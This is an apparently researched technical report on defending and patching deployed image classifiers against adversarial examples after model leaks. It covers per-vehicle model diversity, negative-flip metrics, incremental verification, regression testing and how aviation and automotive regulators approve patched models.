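If the two lines slope in opposite directions and cross in the right place, the regions don't overlap and no attack transfers. When the hidden data is chosen at random, the lines slope the same way half the time, and attacks often transfer.

Later versions can't avoid all the earlier versions' regions. For an attacker who has stolen several versions, Ding and colleagues replace *A*<sub>1</sub> in the formula with the combined area of all the stolen versions' regions. In their example, they can keep transfer at zero for a series of two versions, 17% for four and 37% for eight. They have not proved a similar limit for deep networks.

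The experiments with deep networks used a series of eight versions for each of three tasks. On average, attacks built on one version succeeded against another 19% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13% on skin lesions and 2% on faces. But attackers who combined stolen versions succeeded 75.2% of the time against the eighth CIFAR-10 version. Adding Neo's filter cut this to 22.5%.

That is still slightly above the 20% limit that Shan and colleagues set for a successful recovery. The two studies measured success differently, since Ding and colleagues counted only attacks that had already worked on an earlier version. Even so, this combination also seems to start failing at roughly seven leaks on CIFAR-10, although it clearly outperformed Neo in the same tests.

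Training the candidates takes most of the computation. On one graphics card, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 35 seconds for one model and 29 minutes for all 50. A pass through the skin lesion data took 4.6 hours for all 50. The owner can train the candidates in advance so that a replacement is ready when a leak is discovered. But protecting many labels at once requires more computation, and Ding and colleagues did not have enough computing power to test the method on ImageNet.

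### Giving each car its own models

Neo and its successor protect a model that all users share. In the design by Song and colleagues, each car trains its own set of models after delivery, so a model stolen from one car differs from those in other cars.

The car's computer makes 20 copies of the factory model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and retrains them. This can be up to four times faster than training from scratch. All 20 models then label each road sign, and the car uses the most common answer. A sign altered to fool the factory model usually fools only a few of the new ones, and those tend to give different wrong labels. Disagreement among the models may therefore also indicate an attack.

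On ordinary road signs, the 20 models together were right about 97% of the time, slightly more often than the factory model alone. On altered signs, the majority was right up to 98% of the time. If the car asked the driver whenever the models disagreed too much, accuracy on ordinary signs rose above 99% and nearly all attacks failed. The driver would have to identify roughly one in 25 ordinary signs, and Song and colleagues assume that drivers never make mistakes.

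Training 20 models to read road signs took 45 minutes on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier board, so an electric car could do it while charging overnight. To save computing time while driving, the car can run three models first and add more only if those three don't agree enough. On average it needs between three and eight models per sign, depending on how much agreement the maker requires.

The attackers in these tests used the smallest possible alterations and designed them against the factory model alone, and both choices tend to keep transfer low. Song and colleagues assume that attackers also have the training data, which every car has to carry, and could train their own models, but the tests did not include attacks designed with such models.

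The maker could also create a different copy for each customer before delivery. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider an attacker who experiments on their own car and then alters a sign on a road where the victim will drive. They expect that finding a suitable alteration might take about 10,000 queries, which the attacker couldn't make on someone else's car.

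The researchers' method changes the model's weights directly, without retraining. In its most effective form, it adds artificial weak spots in different places in each copy, so an attacker's search finds one that other copies don't have. With one standard query attack on German road signs, only 0.5% of the alterations that worked on the attacker's copy also worked on the victim's, compared with 6.5% when the researchers trained the copies independently.

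These attackers could see only the labels their own copy produced. Zhang and colleagues rely on hardware protection to keep the weights secret, so their 0.5% result does not apply to someone who has broken that protection. They also found that the method gradually weakens as attackers combine information from several copies. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) proposes a defense against such attackers. A well-funded attacker could easily buy several used cars, and an army may capture several units of the same weapon over the years.

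### Renewing a pool of models

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes a system that replaces its models on a schedule, whether or not anything has leaked. It keeps a pool of ten variants of one base model, some or most of them adversarially trained. A detector sends suspicious images to the adversarially trained models and other images to the rest. In tests, the system replaced the pool after every 1,000 queries.

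On CIFAR-10, with the stricter of two detector settings, the pool labeled 79.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 52.0% under a standard attack. A single adversarially trained model labeled 75.4% and 14.5% correctly. However, the attackers designed this attack against the base model, so the result mainly measures how well the attack transfers to the pool.

Amich and colleagues also tested whether renewing the pool stopped attacks that had worked before. They collected adversarial examples that fooled the first pool and tried them on four later ones. About 87% of the attacks stopped working with handwritten digits, but only about 21% did with CIFAR-10 photographs. The pools all came from the same base model, and random changes evidently left most of its weaknesses in place.

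Renewing the model every 1,000 queries would also be impractical in a car, because the camera takes 1,000 pictures in 33 seconds. The Jetson needed 45 minutes to train 20 sign readers, and the camera would take 81,000 pictures in that time.

The most critical later evaluation, from a different field, is *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023). It tested four systems that switch, combine or renew models, including an earlier version of Morphence and DeepMTD, which works like the design by Song and colleagues. The attackers saw only whether the system classified a program as malicious, and didn't know that it used several models.

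The best transfer attack used about 1,500 queries or fewer to train surrogates and reached success rates of 96% on two collections of Android programs and 42% on a collection of Windows programs. On the Windows collection, Morphence let through only about 1% of the transferred attacks, but attackers who queried it directly still got past it. An adversarial example that fooled DeepMTD or Morphence once fooled it again in all 100 repeat attempts. Rashid and Such conclude that most of these systems don't change enough to stop an attacker from learning how they behave.

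The malware results are weaker evidence against giving each car its own private models than against having all cars share a pool of models. In the malware tests, the attackers queried the same system they later attacked, whereas a car's owner can freely query only their own car. Malware detectors also take lists of program features as input, not photographs, so the success rates may be quite different for road signs.

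### Leaks that nobody notices

Neo is used only after the owner has discovered a breach. Ding and colleagues defend the assumption that owners will discover breaches by pointing out that companies have intrusion detection and access logs on their servers, and that investigators can often trace harmful errors back to the stolen model. Makers can't monitor a disconnected car or a captured drone this way. An investigator might find an altered sign after a crash, but if the attacker is saving the attack for later, there is no crash to investigate yet.

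Neither team addresses leaks that leave no trace. The exposure window runs from the leak until the last affected unit has a replacement model, so with such a leak it could begin years before the maker starts work on the replacement.

Neo also assumes that the attacker can make only a limited number of queries to the new version and doesn't have its weights. In a fleet, the attacker's car receives the update too, which gives the attacker unlimited queries and another chance to copy the weights. Shan and colleagues note that a server's owner can often repair the security hole after a breach, which delays or prevents another breach, but a carmaker can't repair the hole if it is in the chip.

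If the attacker copies the new version, its filter offers little protection, because it checks only for attacks designed on older versions. Recovery then has to wait for the next update. Suppose a maker issues one version a year and each leaks before the next arrives. Seven recoveries would run out in the eighth year of a car that might last 18 years, and the attacker would have had the current model for part of each of those eight years.

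The filter can make leaks worse because it contains all the earlier leaked versions. Someone who opens their first car in the eighth year could get the whole series at once. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They considered a filter that doesn't need the old versions, but found it would take too much computing. They answered two other objections by testing repeated breaches and attackers who know how Neo works.

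An undetected leak does less damage when each unit has its own models. An enemy who captures one drone gets that drone's models, but the other drones use different ones. The attacker also learns the shared factory model and the training data, and can add to this with each further unit they capture. Song and colleagues leave out the case where the attacker extracts the models from the victim's own car.

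Private models also mean that every car runs weights no engineer has tested. In the design by Song and colleagues, the car's computer starts using a new model once it is accurate enough on a set of ordinary pictures. That check doesn't measure how the model handles altered pictures.

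## How can one tell whether a patched model is safer than the old one?

To find out whether a patched model is safer, its maker has to compare it with the old one on each test picture, both with and without attacks. A higher average score is not enough, because an update that corrects many errors nearly always introduces some new ones. When researchers replaced hardened image classifiers with more robust ones, the new model was vulnerable on 2% to 6% of the test pictures where the old one had resisted attack. Some training methods prevent many of the new errors on ordinary pictures, but a method designed to prevent new weaknesses to attack as well had little effect on those weaknesses. A mathematical proof can rule out new weaknesses within narrow limits. Verification software can sometimes reuse parts of the old model's proof, but mainly for small networks and small changes.

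### New errors behind a better average

Suppose a maker tests two versions of a sign reader on the same 10,000 pictures. The old version gets 9,000 right and the new one 9,200, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. But 150 of the pictures that the old version got right are now wrong. Each of these is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is their share of all the test pictures:

150 / 10,000 = 1.5%.

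The new version made 200 fewer errors overall despite introducing 150 new ones, so it must have corrected 350 of the old version's 1,000 errors. Accuracy would have risen by the same two points if it had corrected 200 errors and introduced none, or corrected all 1,000 and introduced 800.

New errors can do more harm than old ones of the same kind. Drivers may have learned that their car misreads the sign at a certain junction, and engineers may have written a rule to catch it, but nobody has prepared for an error introduced by an update. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed the negative flip rate partly for this reason in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They say companies update trained models only sporadically because a new model's new errors can break software that processes its output, even if the model is better on average.

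Negative flips appear even when the design and the data stay the same. Yan and colleagues compared two large networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labeled 78.3% of the pictures correctly, but their results differed on 10.4% of them. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one network with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2% with no gain in accuracy. When the researchers replaced AlexNet, the 2012 model, with one of these much more accurate networks, about 3% of the pictures still went from correctly to incorrectly labeled.

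A more accurate model makes fewer errors that could count as flips, so Yan and colleagues also calculate a relative rate. They divide the flip rate by the rate expected if the two models made their errors independently. In the sign-reader example, the expected rate is 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%, so the relative rate is 1.5% / 7.2%, or about 21%.

Neither rate measures how serious the flips are. Misreading a 30 km/h sign as 20 is mostly a nuisance, while missing a stop sign can kill someone. With only 150 flips, an engineer could look at every one before deciding whether to release the update.

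### Training the new model to keep the old one's correct answers

A maker could avoid all negative flips by shipping the old model again, but that would correct nothing. Ordinary distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one, has a similar problem because the new model also learns the old one's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore make the new model imitate the old one more strongly on pictures that the old one got right. In the version that worked best, training minimizes

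*L*(θ, *x*, *y*) + λ(α + β·**1**[old model right on *x*]) · ½‖*h*(*x*) − *h*<sub>old</sub>(*x*)‖<sup>2</sup>,

where *h* and *h*<sub>old</sub> are the two models' raw scores and **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalizes any difference from the old model's scores, with weight α on every picture and an extra weight β where the old model was right. The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

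Yan and colleagues tested this by training the same design twice on ImageNet. The method cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate stayed almost the same (30.3% without the method and 30.5% with it). Replacing each version with a group of models that average their scores cut the flip rate further, to 1.70%, but the group had 187 million weights instead of 12 million, which would be a lot for a car's computer. Simply giving more weight to pictures the old model got right helped a little on ImageNet, but it raised the flip rate from 7.8% to 11.1% on a collection of plant and animal photographs.

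Updates that add new labels are harder. If a country introduces a new road sign, the sign reader needs another label, and it may then mistake some of the old signs for the new one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of the margin, which is the gap between the score for the correct label and the highest other score. Margins tend to shrink as the number of labels grows, so a slight change in the model can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

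Their method adds a fixed bonus *k* to the scores of all the new labels, but only during training. If *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the score for label *i*, the training error for a picture with correct label *y* is

−log( *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*y*</sub> + Δ<sub>*y*</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *e*<sup>*z*<sub>*i*</sub> + Δ<sub>*i*</sub></sup> ),

where Δ is *k* for new labels and 0 for old ones. To get an old sign right despite the bonus, the network has to learn stronger evidence for it. Once training ends, the bonus disappears and the old signs keep their wider margins. On its own this would leave the network poor at recognizing the new signs, so it also learns from two other models, the old one and a fresh one trained on all the labels.

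Ricci and colleagues compared the two methods on updates that added labels. The table gives the versions that match raw scores.

| Training method | Negative flips, CIFAR-100 | Negative flips, ImageNet | Errors on old ImageNet labels | Errors on all ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 14.0% | 9.2% | 28.4% | 32.9% |
| Positive-congruent training | 12.1% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 34.7% |
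| Margin-preserving training | 9.3% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 34.1% |

The old model misclassified 25.6% of the pictures with old labels, so the untreated update made it less accurate on those labels. Margin-preserving training avoided that but led to slightly more errors overall. Another version, which matches probabilities instead of raw scores, had almost the same flip rate on ImageNet (6.1%) and no more errors overall than the untreated update. A sign reader with a few dozen labels would probably have far fewer flips than these models, which distinguish up to 1,000 kinds of object. Both methods aim to preserve accuracy on ordinary pictures, and neither trains on attacks.

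### New weaknesses in a more robust model

A robustness negative flip is a picture on which no attack succeeded against the old model, but one succeeds against the new model. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, introduced the term and define the rate as the share of test pictures for which

*f*<sub>old</sub>(*x′*) = *y* and *f*<sub>new</sub>(*x″*) ≠ *y*.

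Here *x′* is the most harmful alteration the tester can find against the old model, and *x″* is the most harmful one against the new model, both within the same limit. The tester has to attack each model separately because replaying old adversarial examples would miss weaknesses specific to the new model.

Angioni and colleagues attacked seven hardened CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench on 2,000 test pictures each, with the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each color value. Under attack, the models misclassified between 36.7% and 44.2% of the pictures. The researchers then considered every possible replacement of one model by another. Even when the new model was more robust on average, the rate of robustness negative flips, where the old model withstood the attack on a picture but the new one did not, was roughly 2% to 6%.

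In one such update, errors under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, but 126 pictures (6.30%) were robustness negative flips, meaning they became newly vulnerable. Another 144 became newly protected, for a net gain of 18. If the two models were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Counting flips can therefore also help a maker judge whether the average has really improved.

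The researchers then designed a training method to prevent both kinds of flip, robustness-congruent adversarial training. It starts from a source model, usually a more robust one that someone has already trained, and fine-tunes it. For each training picture, a program searches for the alteration *x′* within the limit that makes the following sum as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to make the sum smaller:

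γ*L*(θ, *x′*, *y*) + α*D*(*h*, *h*<sub>source</sub>) + β·**1**[old model right on *x′*]·*D*(*h*, *h*<sub>old</sub>).

*D* is half the squared distance between two models' raw scores for *x′*, and the weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps the model close to the robust source model on every altered picture, so that fine-tuning doesn't make it less robust. The third keeps it close to the old model only on altered pictures that the old model still labels correctly.

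Angioni and colleagues tested the method on ten updates with many robustness flips. They compared it with positive-congruent training and with a simple combination of positive-congruent and adversarial training. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, from installing the new model unchanged. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Training method | Ordinary errors | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
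|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent | −4.6 | −1.6 | +15.1 | +11.1 |
| Positive-congruent, with adversarial training | −2.6 | −1.1 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| Robustness-congruent | −1.6 | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

Positive-congruent training did best by the usual measures but badly damaged robustness. In the worst case, errors on unaltered pictures fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, while errors under attack rose from 41% to 84%. The method fine-tunes on unaltered pictures, so it probably undid the model's hardening against attacks. A maker who checked only accuracy and flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) on unaltered pictures would have approved that update.

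Robustness-congruent training avoided this damage, but it hardly reduced the new weaknesses. On average, robustness negative flips fell from 4.9% to 4.7% of the pictures, or by about four pictures in 2,000, and in three of the ten updates they increased. Angioni and colleagues say that the method reduces the problem but doesn't prevent it. They also prove that adding such a constraint doesn't stop training from approaching the best permitted model as the amount of data grows, but the proof doesn't guarantee a low flip rate for any particular update. For now, a maker has to expect some new weaknesses in every patch and test for them.

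### Thirty months of retraining a malware detector

Each of these experiments covered one update, but equipment in service for 15 years may get many. The nearest evidence on a long series of updates comes from software that detects malicious Android apps. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month, using correct labels for the 400 new apps each detector was least sure about. Because a detector's robustness "may change with every update," they attacked each month's version for 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, by adding harmless-looking code to malicious apps.

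The reported results are averages over the 30 months, so they don't show how much robustness changed from one month to the next. But five runs of the whole experiment, each with a different random starting point, do show how much chance can matter. For a detector called DRMD, the F1 score, which combines how much malware a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct, averaged 43.6 with a standard deviation of 1.0. One attack succeeded against the same detector 46% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Detectors with the same design and almost the same F1 score could therefore differ greatly in robustness. Most other designs varied much less under that attack.

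Retraining on ordinary new apps gave little protection against an attacker with white-box access, who succeeded at least 95.7% of the time against all but one of the existing detectors without a built-in guarantee. Herzog and colleagues then allowed the attacked apps into the monthly training data. This reduced the attacker's success rate from 100% to 26% against DRMD, but only to 97% against TIF, another recent detector, and the rate stayed at 100% against Drebin, an older one. A maker who adds known attacks to the training data therefore still has to test whether the retrained model resists them.

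The researchers' own detector, MalSets, avoids the problem because its structure ensures that adding something to an app can never lower the app's malware score, whatever the weights are. None of the added-code attacks succeeded against it in any month. The guarantee lowered its F1 score from 48.1 to 38.4, but it holds after every retraining, so nobody has to establish it again. It doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious code, and it has no obvious equivalent for cameras, since a sticker on a sign both adds something and covers something up.

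The comparison with vehicles is imperfect in other ways too. Apps change quickly, and 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never appeared in the training year. Road signs change slowly, so an update may alter a sign reader less. But a car may have to run a bad update for a year or more, while a detector gets a new update the next month.

### Reusing an old proof

Tests cover only the inputs and attacks that someone tried. A formal verifier can prove that a network gives the right answer for every input within a stated range, such as every version of a picture made by slightly changing the brightness of its pixels. *Proof Sharing and Transfer for Boosting Neural Network Verification* (Singh, 2022) says experts may write 10,000 to 100,000 such requirements for a safety-critical network. Each proof applies only to the weights that were verified. Even fine-tuning a driving system's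 network can invalidate its earlier safety results, according to *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*. The maker then has to repeat the verification from the start, unless the verifier can reuse some of its earlier work.

The usual exact method is branch and bound. Many networks consist of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum *t* if it is positive and zero otherwise. The verifier first calculates a cautious lower bound on the network's safety margin over the whole range of inputs. If the bound is at least zero, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier picks a neuron and considers separately the cases where *t* is positive and where it isn't. Each case is simpler, so its bound is more precise. The verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found an input on which the network fails. A network with *n* such neurons has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup>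 cases, so the method is impractical for large networks.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that a slightly changed network usually needs almost the same splits as the original. Their tool, IVAN, saves the tree of splits from the old proof, removes the splits that helped little, and starts the new proof from the cases that remain. It checks each of these cases with the new weights and splits further where necessary, so the result is a complete proof for the new network.

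The IVAN paper illustrates this with a network of four neurons. The first bound was −7, too low for a proof, and the verifier needed four splits and nine bound calculations to finish. For a version with slightly different weights, starting from scratch also took nine calculations. Starting from the old tree's final cases took five, and starting from IVAN's shortened tree took three.

On classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as checking from scratch. On ACAS Xu, a set of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, it was 3.8 times as fast. The largest gain was 43-fold. An average gain of 2.4 would cut a week of checking to about three days, which is useful while a known weakness remains unpatched. But each ACAS Xu network has only 300 neurons, and the classifiers process very small pictures.

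An earlier tool, FANC, saves templates, which are ranges of values inside the network that the verifier has already shown lead to the right answer. If the values for a new case fall within a template that also holds for the changed network, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) reports that FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as a leading verifier on networks with some weights removed or stored less precisely. FANC also covered rotations, brightness changes and patches on the image, which matter more for road signs than tiny changes to every pixel.

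Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, that careless use of templates can make verification slower. Their tool, FastCert, chooses where to put templates and drops them when they are unlikely to help. This made it 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing method of reusing templates. In one test with 750,000 questions about ten pictures of digits, verification was 1.41 times as fast as it was without templates.

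Another successor, Olive, from *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is faster than IVAN mainly when the new network has a failure to find, so it could help a maker reject a bad patch sooner. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times from storing combinations of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's idea to a series of similar questions. The methods in these last two papers reuse results between questions about one network, so they could speed up the checks on a patched model but couldn't carry over results from the old one.

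Incremental verification, which reuses results from verifying the old model, suits small corrections better and is least useful after a leak. It generally requires two networks with the same design and similar weights (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025). If an update changes a network's behavior substantially, many of the old results no longer carry over (*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). A replacement for a leaked model has to behave differently under attack, and Neo trains each new version from scratch to achieve that. The maker would probably have to verify such a replacement from the beginning.

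For small corrections, a maker can also try to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. *Revisiting Differential Verification* studies this for networks that developers have pruned and retrained after validating them. Such a proof could show that a patch did not change ordinary behavior, but the new network would then also repeat the old one's mistakes.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) applies reuse to randomized smoothing, because exact proofs can't handle networks for ImageNet. Suppose the old model gives the winning label to at least a share *p* of the noisy copies, and the new model disagrees with the old one on at most a share ζ. The new model must then give that label to at least *p* − ζ of them, which guarantees a radius of

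*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p* − ζ).

If the two models agree on all of 1,000 noisy copies, ζ is below 0.7% with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the guaranteed radius shrinks only from 0.64 to 0.62, and the maker avoids running the new model on 10,000 copies or more. A real patched model would disagree with the old one on some copies, so the maker would need to test more copies or accept a smaller radius. Even if the radius did not shrink at all, the new guarantee would have the same limits as the old one.

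### A test collection that keeps past attacks

Since proofs cover so little, most of the evidence for a patch has to come from tests. Software engineers repeat a collection of tests, called a regression test set, after every change. For a sign reader, the set could contain ordinary pictures and every earlier version's answers to them, so that engineers can count the flips. It should also contain photographs, taken with the car's own camera from several distances, of every altered sign that has ever fooled a version, such as the one with the strip of tape that fooled the Teslas.

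The collection also needs the programs that made the attacks. A stored adversarial example was fitted to the old weights, so it may fail against new ones by luck. For example, most of the old attacks on handwritten digits failed after Morphence-2.0 renewed its models, but that test didn't measure how well the new models would resist new attacks. A patch can also block a published trick without fixing the underlying weakness, as Cylance's probably did. The engineers should replay the old attacks to check that known tricks no longer work, then run the attack programs on the new model to look for other weaknesses.

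If engineers train the patched model on the stored attacks, its score on them will no longer be a good measure of how well it resists other attacks. Its scores on the two can differ widely, as Dai and colleagues found with their spatial attack. A maker could keep one family of attacks out of training and use it only for the final test.

The number of tests limits what a clean result can establish. If a failure has probability *p* on each test, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So if 2,000 pictures produce no flips, the maker can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about 0.15%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 pictures with no flips. These limits apply only if the test pictures resemble those the car's camera will take in ordinary use. They don't apply to an attack, because an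 attacker will look for the rare pictures that cause flips.

Until every car has the update, the collection also contains attacks that work on cars still in use, so the maker has to guard it as carefully as the model's weights.

### Keeping the test tools working

Most of the programs that researchers use to attack and test models are free software, and many of their developers stop maintaining them within a few years. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 such tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. On January 21, 2026, only five had received any changes to their main version in the previous 180 days. Of the rest, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the other one had closed it to changes. The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was 3.39 years, and only about 30% were still active after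 five, so a car that lasts 18 years could outlast several of them.

Popular tools are not always maintained. CleverHans, one of the best-known attack libraries, has more than 6,400 GitHub stars but was among the inactive tools. An inactive tool may still run well, but it may stop working with newer versions of the software it depends on. It may also lack attacks published since its last update, so a patched model could pass only because the test is out of date.

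Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of each tool, whether anyone still maintains it, and which other software it needs. A maker could also keep a complete working copy of the original test system to reproduce old results, and a current version that includes new attacks. Someone has to pay for this work long after production of that type of car has ended.

When the attack tool used for testing changes, engineers need to test both the old model and the patched one with the new tool. A stronger attack can sharply lower a model's score, as AutoAttack did for some published defenses. A patched model that scored 40% under the new tool could therefore look worse than an old model that scored 60% under the old tool, even if the patched model were more robust.

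## Who must approve a patched model, and on what evidence?

For aircraft, and for cars in countries that approve them before sale, the authority that approved the original design makes the final decision on a patched model. The maker usually judges first whether the change needs a new approval. Patched US weapons go back to military testers. All these regimes require evidence that the new version is safe, but none sets a pass mark for resisting adversarial examples. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has gone furthest in approving updates in advance. Its method suits changes that a maker can foresee, so it often doesn't cover the response to a new attack.

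### Why patching and approval conflict

An approval rests on tests of one version of a model. Suppose a carmaker learns that a strip of tape makes its approved sign-reading model misread a speed limit, and trains a second version that reads the sign correctly. The carmaker can install the second version at once, even though the approval tests don't cover its weights, or wait for approval while its cars run a model that people know how to fool.

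Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. A correction to ten lines of brake software leaves the other lines unchanged, and engineers can usually work out what it affects. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that designers of conventional systems can trace each low-level requirement up to a requirement for the whole system. In a trained network, nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves, and retraining may change every weight.

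Test coverage, the share of a program that its tests have exercised, hardly helps in judging a neural network, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input uses all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. Engineers therefore have to collect a patched model's answers on test inputs all over again.

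Approval doesn't require a model without faults, however. In a presentation on their planned aviation standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two standards bodies describe a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they allow a qualified one to have open problem reports. An authority can therefore knowingly leave a weakness in service. Someone has to weigh that weakness against the risks of the patch, and the main sets of rules assign the job differently:

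| Rules | Changes that trigger a review | Who decides | Are attacks on the model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for cars | Those that affect an approval or its documents | The maker first, then the approval authority | Only if the maker's risk assessment includes them |
| EU and US rules for aircraft | Those with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | The maker for minor changes, the authority for major ones | In EASA's guidance, but not in the draft industry standard |
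| US directive on autonomy in weapons | Changes to how the system operates | Military testers, and senior officials for large changes | Yes, in general terms |
| EU AI Act | Unplanned changes that affect compliance or purpose | Often the maker | Yes, in general terms |
| FDA change plans | Changes outside the approved plan | The FDA | Through its cybersecurity requirements |

### Cars under UN Regulations 155 and 156

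EU countries, Britain and Japan, among others, apply two UN regulations to new types of car. In the United States, which does not apply them, carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, so no authority has to approve a patched sign reader before its release.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity, requires a maker to notify the approval authority of every modification to a vehicle type that affects its cybersecurity performance or the required documents. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the vehicle, or it can assess the change and ask for a new test report. The regulation doesn't list changes that always need retesting, so the decision depends largely on the authority's judgment.

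The second, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), covers software updates, including those to cars already sold. The software firm itemis explains that the maker must assess whether each update affects the existing type approval or requires an extension. This applies to updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air. The maker also keeps an identification number for the software behind each approved system and must be able to show which versions belong to it. A sign reader can easily be part of an approved system, because the EU requires new cars to have a speed assistance system.

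In May 2026, a UN working group was still discussing the continued validity of approvals and how to number approvals for software updates, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs. One question in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* is when an update to a registered car requires a number for each approval the maker assessed.

Regulation 155's long annex of threats does not mention machine learning or adversarial examples. It does list extracting proprietary software and cryptographic keys from a car, and manipulating the data a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. One protection it suggests against falsified sensor data is to compare several sources, much like checking a sign reader against a map.

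A sticker on a road sign is harder to classify, because the attacker never touches the car. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a maker could argue that a sticker isn't a cyber threat, much as Mobileye did about a projected road sign. But makers must also consider "any other relevant risk" in their risk assessment, so an authority has grounds to ask about altered signs.

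The authority or its testing body checks documents and then tests a sample of the security measures, concentrating on the risks that the maker rated as high in that assessment. If the maker rated altered signs as a low risk, the authority may never test the car with one.

The regulation also puts pressure on makers to patch. They must keep monitoring for new attacks, including attacks on cars already on the road, and report at least once a year on whether their protections still work. If a protection no longer works, the authority can require the maker to fix it. When a threat needs a response, the maker must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define. A maker could therefore be required to fix a model quickly while waiting for the same authority to accept the fix.

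Approval files can become a security problem too. An authority that grants an approval has 14 days to upload it and its supporting documents to a database shared with authorities in other countries. The documents describe the risks and protections. If they included a working attack, they would need guarding as carefully as the maker's own test collection. A working attack probably belongs with the additional material that the regulation lets makers keep themselves and show to inspectors.

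A carmaker's security duties last until no vehicle of the type is in operation, but the approval documents only have to remain available for ten years after production ends. Many cars will outlast that period, so an engineer who patches one might no longer have the original test results to compare against. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request for guidance on the legal basis for such duties after production ends, and on which authority they are owed to.

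### Aircraft and the difference between learned and learning AI

The FAA and its EU counterpart, EASA, divide changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. In the EU, an approved design organization can classify its own changes and approve the minor ones, while major changes generally need EASA's approval. The FAA lets manufacturers handle minor changes by a method it has accepted. A retrained model would be hard to classify as a minor change if pilots rely on its output, even if the new file is the same size and runs on the same chip.

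In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays the same in operation and so includes frozen models, from learning AI, which continues to change. The developer of a learned model can record data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and deploy the result, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The agency acknowledges that this limits how often developers can issue updates, and says that assurance methods should include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for a revision. That leaves room for a shorter review of a small patch, though the agency doesn't specify in the roadmap what such a review would contain.

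Nobody can approve each version of a learning AI separately, because new versions arise during operation. Either the assurance would have to cover the learning process, or the aircraft would have to check each change as it happens. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification. The design by Song and colleagues, in which each car trains its own sign readers, is learning AI by this definition and would be among the hardest to approve.

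No finished industry standard exists for either kind. SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing one since they formed a joint committee in 2019, and a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The first issue will cover only supervised models that don't change in operation, and it will exclude the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, which apply to equipment whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. In August 2025, the two organizations hoped to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31.

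This standard won't cover how to approve a security patch, because information security is outside its scope. A separate group is preparing a report on that subject, and EUROCAE listed that report as a draft too. As things stand, a maker could comply fully with the future standard without providing any evidence about adversarial examples.

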